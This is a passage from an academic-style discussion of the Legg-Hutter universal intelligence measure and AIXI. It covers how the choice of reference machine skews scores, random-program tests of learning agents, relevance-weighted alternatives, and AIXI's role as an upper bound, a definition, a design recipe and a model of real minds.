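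The choice of universal machine can almost entirely determine how intelligent an agent is measured to be. Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, takes any environment μ and constructs a universal machine on which the one-bit program "1" produces it. Programs for all other environments must start with a long row of 0s, after which the machine behaves like an ordinary one. With 21 zeros, all the other environments together have a weight of less than one in a million, so an agent's measured intelligence is half its reward in μ, to within a millionth. If μ is noughts and crosses, the measure depends almost entirely on how well the agent plays that game.

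The measure can also give AIXI a very low score. Suppose an AIXI is built on an ordinary machine. We can define an environment that gives no reward after that AIXI's first action and the maximum reward after any other, then choose a second machine that gives this environment 99 per cent of the weight. Leike and Hutter show that, when the measure uses the second machine, this AIXI scores at most 0.01, while any agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.99. They also show that any computable policy, including doing nothing, scores as close to the maximum as we like on some machine.

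These machines are rigged, and a critic has to show that ordinary ones also cause trouble. Two further criticisms try to do this.

### Easy questions and surprising scores

Hibbard objects that the measure favours short programs when it should favour long ones. Occam's razor justifies favouring short programs in Solomonoff induction, where each program is a possible explanation of the data. In an intelligence test, however, the programs are the questions, and longer programs pose harder questions, which arguably deserve more weight. No weighting can keep favouring longer programs indefinitely, because infinitely many environments have to share a finite total weight, so the weights must eventually shrink towards zero. All but a tiny part of the score therefore comes from a finite number of environments, whichever machine we use, and a lucky first move in an easy environment can count for more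 than skilful play in a difficult one.

Alexander (2019) says in *Intelligence via ultrafilters* that environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less almost completely determine the score, even though almost all environments are more complex than that. The figure of 100 is best read as an illustration. Hibbard's argument shows that some finite list of environments determines nearly the whole score, but the length of that list depends on the machine.

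Giving equal weight to environments of the same size would not help. Hibbard considers finite machines that never return to an earlier state, and proves a no-free-lunch theorem for agents: if all such machines with the same number of states count equally, every agent gets the same score. A useful measure has to favour environments in which the past helps predict the future, which the universal prior at least does.

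The simple environments that dominate the score may also do little to distinguish between agents. Hernández-Orallo (2016), in *AI Evaluation*, notes that in most environments all agents would score the same, or get stuck after a few steps. Randomly generated environments are very unlikely to contain social behaviour, an omission the Darwin-Wallace distribution is meant to correct.

The most awkward evidence comes from a test taken by both people and a program that used Q-learning, a simple method that keeps a table of how much reward to expect from each action in each situation. *Analysis of first prototype universal intelligence tests* (2011) reports that the people did no better than the program, although its authors do not consider Q-learning very intelligent. They think their use of a universal distribution is one reason for this result.

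That may not be the main explanation. The environments had only three, six or nine randomly connected states, and rewards moved along a fixed random path. Legg and Veness point out that this is far from sampling programs on a universal machine, and suspect that such random patterns suit algorithms better than people. Hernández-Orallo, who helped to develop the test, adds that it did not adapt to the person taking it and contained only simple patterns, with no social behaviour. The result shows that a test can be mathematically neutral between species and still miss what people are good at, but it is weak evidence about the Legg-Hutter measure itself.

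### Sampling environments at random

Legg and Veness tried to find out whether the measure behaves sensibly on a machine that nobody has rigged. Their reference machine was BF, a programming language with only eight symbols, to which they added a ninth that produces random values. They generated random programs, treated each as an environment, and averaged an agent's rewards over N of them:

$$\hat\Upsilon(\pi)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat V_{p_i}^{\pi}$$

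Here pᵢ is the i-th program, and the hat on V means the reward comes from a single trial. The formula needs no weights because random sampling already produces short programs more often than long ones. They gave each program 1,000 steps of computation per cycle and discarded those that needed more. They also ran every program twice, once with its rewards reversed, so an agent acting at random would score zero.

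In trials of 100,000 cycles, the agents ranked in the order the researchers expected. The random agent came last, behind an agent that only tracked the average reward of each action. Three versions of Q-learning ranked above these two, with the more refined versions scoring higher. MC-AIXI, a version of the approximation that predicts with context trees, came first, but it learned more slowly than the others and did not come first in shorter trials. Giving it more time to plan raised its score. The results changed little when the researchers varied the number of symbols on the tape or the order in which the program printed its output.

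This is good evidence that the measure can rank simple learning programs on a natural machine. But all the variations used the same language, and no people or animals took the test. The sampled programs suggest why a person might do badly. Those with fewer than five symbols were not very interesting, and by 30 symbols many seemed incomprehensible to the researchers. A room with a ball in it is easy for a person to understand, but a BF program for it would be much longer.

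Legg and Veness recognise the problem. They suggest that a more complex reference machine might include three-dimensional space and elementary physics. In the extreme case, they say, the test would simulate reality, with each challenge as likely as it is in the real world. They chose a simple machine because complex ones are much harder to build.

### Weighting environments by relevance

If the weights should reflect our world, we could choose them openly instead of hiding them in a machine. In *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence* (2010), Ben Goertzel defines "pragmatic general intelligence" as the ability to achieve goals in environments, relative to a prior distribution over both. In outline,

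$$\text{score}(\pi)=\sum_{\mu,\,g}P(\mu,g)\times\text{success of }\pi\text{ at goal }g\text{ in environment }\mu$$

P is the probability of meeting that goal in that environment. A second version of the measure also accounts for how much computation the agent uses.

Suppose one agent achieves 90 per cent of its goals in worlds of abstract bit patterns and 20 per cent in worlds of objects and people, while a second agent achieves 50 and 80 per cent respectively. If abstract worlds have 99 per cent of the weight, the first agent scores higher, by about 0.89 to 0.50. If they have 10 per cent, the second scores higher, by 0.77 to 0.27, even though neither agent has changed.

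The difficulty is choosing P. Goertzel (2009), in *Toward a General Theory of General Intelligence*, proposes an "embodied communication prior", which favours the goals and environments of agents that have bodies and interact socially. He presents it as a middle way between too much mathematical generality and too much anthropomorphism. Hibbard instead suggests writing the environments in an ordinary programming language with numerical variables, and setting a minimum and maximum length for the programs. Short programs that calculate with numbers mostly respond to similar actions in similar ways, as the physical world does.

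Defenders of the Legg-Hutter measure can do something similar. *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) says that the test can reflect world knowledge if we condition the complexity measure, replacing K(μ) with K(μ | w), where w is a record of what we know. An environment that follows known physics then has a short description. The record w is the memory bank from the discussion of reference machines, and using it leaves little practical difference between the two camps. Both must decide what belongs in w or P, and Goertzel's version makes that decision harder to overlook.

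### AIXI as an upper bound

In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein and colleagues argue for AIXI as the theoretical limit of machine intelligence. They want to reason about systems far more capable than people, and extrapolating from present systems may mislead, so they also work down from a mathematically understood limit. They compare AIXI to thermodynamics, which sets limits on engines without explaining how to build one.

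They add that a fair comparison must give both systems the same data. AIXI is a learning algorithm, so it should be compared with a network's architecture and training method. To compare it with a trained language model, we must first let AIXI see all of the model's training data. This answers part of the objection about missing biases, since text written by people contains a great deal of information about objects, causes and grammar.

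Genewein and colleagues accept that a transformer may still beat AIXI on a particular set of benchmarks, but they say AIXI is sure to win eventually as the set grows broader and approaches the Legg-Hutter average. This does not tell us how broad the set must be before AIXI wins, and the transformer might still do better on all the tasks that matter to people.

An upper bound on an average may provide very little information about one world. By Hutter's lowest estimate, a program for the laws of physics takes 16,000 bits, so the world it specifies has a weight of about 2⁻¹⁶⁰⁰⁰. That world can contribute no more than this to the average, and the theorem alone would allow AIXI to earn nothing there. AIXI's beliefs change with observation, and a single picture can carry more than 16,000 bits of evidence, but AIXI must be willing to take the actions that would provide that evidence. Genewein and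 colleagues write that AIXI automatically solves the problem of when to explore, but the dogmatic prior shows that the quality of this solution depends on AIXI's beliefs.

The theorem therefore still holds, but AIXI with a given prior is an upper bound only for agents that we judge by that same prior. An agent whose prior suits our world better can earn more reward in it, and no general formula limits how much more. Genewein and colleagues consider replacing the set of all computable tasks with those of present or future human interest. Excluding all other tasks would invalidate many of the guarantees, so they also mention changing only the tasks' probabilities. That would give a more relevant bound, but the bound would apply only relative to the prior someone had chosen.

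The objection affects the loss bound for pure prediction less, because that bound holds in every world, including ours, and no choice of actions can keep the predictor from seeing the data.

### AIXI as a definition of intelligence

The objection is more serious for the measure, because nothing an agent learns can change the weights the measure gives to environments. If environments with objects, causes and other people have little weight, mastering them adds little to an agent's score.

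A defender can reply that general intelligence ought to include strange worlds as well as familiar ones. That is a reasonable definition, and it explains why Deep Blue, which could only play chess, does not count as generally intelligent. But it does not determine how much weight each strange world should get. Chollet's case against a universal scale has the same gap. Two people who accept the definition can still disagree about which of two limited agents is more intelligent if they choose different ordinary programming languages as reference machines.

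Alexander tries to avoid weights by treating environments as voters, each of which votes for whichever of two agents earns more reward in it. With finitely many voters, Arrow's impossibility theorem rules out any reasonable way of combining the votes that doesn't let one voter decide everything. With infinitely many, reasonable ways exist, and each corresponds to a free ultrafilter, a mathematical object that determines which sets of environments count as a winning majority. Mathematicians can prove that free ultrafilters exist but cannot exhibit one, so nobody can use the method to compare real agents. Different ultrafilters can also rank the same two agents differently, so the method replaces the choice of weights with a choice of ultrafilter.

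The measure is still useful in a more limited role. If researchers name the machine in advance, as Legg and Veness did, a score shows how well an agent copes with environments that are simple in that machine's language. We should not expect the score to rank agents by general intelligence.

### AIXI as a plan for building agents

The critics are mostly right here, though uncomputability is a poor argument for their view. Genewein and colleagues agree with much of that view. They write that giving a brute-force search more computing power fails on almost every realistic problem, including chess, and that the big improvements come from better inductive biases, rules of thumb and shortcuts for planning. They also concede that the theory of universal AI has not been the main force behind modern AI.

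They still think the theory suggests a recipe, which is to train a large network to predict as wide a range of data as possible and then add explicit search and planning. They think this resembles how developers already build agents from language models, and gives some reason to think the approach can achieve a lot. They say the argument is neither complete nor conclusive. Sterkenburg's criticism also applies to it, because nearly any predictor counts as an approximation to Solomonoff induction on some machine.

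The recipe is right that biases can come from data. Nobody has to program a concept of causation into a network trained on a million explanations of why things happened. Genewein and colleagues suggest handling the choice of reference machine in the same way, by collecting as much data as possible from interesting sources and training on all of it. The choice of sources then supplies the biases that the choice of machine supplied before.

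Such data might also protect an agent from dogma, because records of other people's choices can reveal what lies behind doors that the agent would never have opened itself. These records can't fully replace trying the doors. The person who chose a door may have known where the prize was, and an agent that ignores this will draw the wrong conclusion. A builder who takes AIXI as a guide therefore needs at least a prior suited to the world and a safe way to explore, neither of which AIXI's formula supplies.

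### AIXI as a model of real minds and machines

A description of how people or existing machines behave has to include their biases. Goertzel and Monroe, in *Toward a General Model of Human-Like General Intelligence*, argue that any real intelligence with limited resources will combine general principles, such as Solomonoff induction, with structures that reflect the tasks and surroundings it developed in. AIXI with a plain reference machine has only the general principles, so it would be a bad model of a newborn colt.

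We could repair AIXI by conditioning its prior on the right experience, such as a language model's training text or the history of a species. But the experience would then account for most of the behaviour, and nobody can calculate what the conditioned prior predicts.

AIXI is also not part of the world it models, unlike any real agent. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* proposes its embedded agents as a theoretical model of agents built on language models, since both predict their own actions along with everything else.

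An embedded agent can behave very differently from one like AIXI. Suppose two identical copies of an agent each have to cooperate or defect, without communicating. Each copy gets more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both get more if both cooperate than if both defect. An agent that treats its choice as separate from the rest of the world will defect. An embedded agent can reason that its copy will probably choose as it does, and cooperate. Researchers can test which of these a given language model does, but a better prior over physical environments would not settle it.

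The parts of the theory that hold for many priors are more promising as descriptions. Leike and Hutter point out that dogmatic priors can affect Bayesian agents in general, including ones with far fewer hypotheses than AIXI. A person who is sure that all dogs bite, and so avoids them, is in much the same position as the agent at machine 3, because nothing that happens to them will count against the belief.
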